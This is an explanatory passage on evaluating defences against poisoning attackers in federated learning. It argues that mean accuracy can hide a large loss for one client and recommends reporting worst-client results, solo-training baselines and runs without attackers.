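A is more robust by the definition that He and colleagues use, because its mean is one point higher. Yet one client loses 25 points by taking part, and only the last three rows show this. Noise isn't a reason to prefer the mean here either. If each client has 100 test examples and the two tests are independent, the standard error of the difference between the means is about 1.8 points, so A's advantage could easily be chance. The two worst clients differ by 26 points, and the standard error of that difference is less than 7.

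If the tenth client notices the problem under A and goes back to its own model, it has 70% accuracy, only a point less than under B. If the other nine keep their 84%, they are four points better off than under B. A is then the better defence for almost everyone, provided harmed clients can recognise the harm and leave.

The departure could change the others' results, though. With four attackers, the ratio of attackers to honest clients rises from 4/10 to 4/9 when one honest client leaves, so under plain averaging the attackers could flip labels with margins up to 0.44 instead of 0.40. The nine would be better off under B if the departure lowered each one's accuracy by more than four points. The tenth client may also leave under B, since a gain of one point might not justify taking part.

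Choosing between A and B therefore requires the mean, the worst-client accuracy and each client's accuracy when training alone. To find out what caused the tenth client's 45% accuracy under defence A, researchers also need a run without attackers. If the client reaches 83% in that run, the largest individual loss is at least 38 points, and the defence has failed to stop the attack. If it reaches only 46%, the attack barely affected this client, and the collaboration or the defence itself is causing the low accuracy.

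With ten clients, it is simplest to print all ten accuracies for each of the three runs, with the number of test examples and the mix of classes in each test. A report on a thousand clients could give the mean, the worst-tenth accuracy, the number of clients that did worse than they would have by training alone, and the largest drop in accuracy for any one client, with intervals for each.
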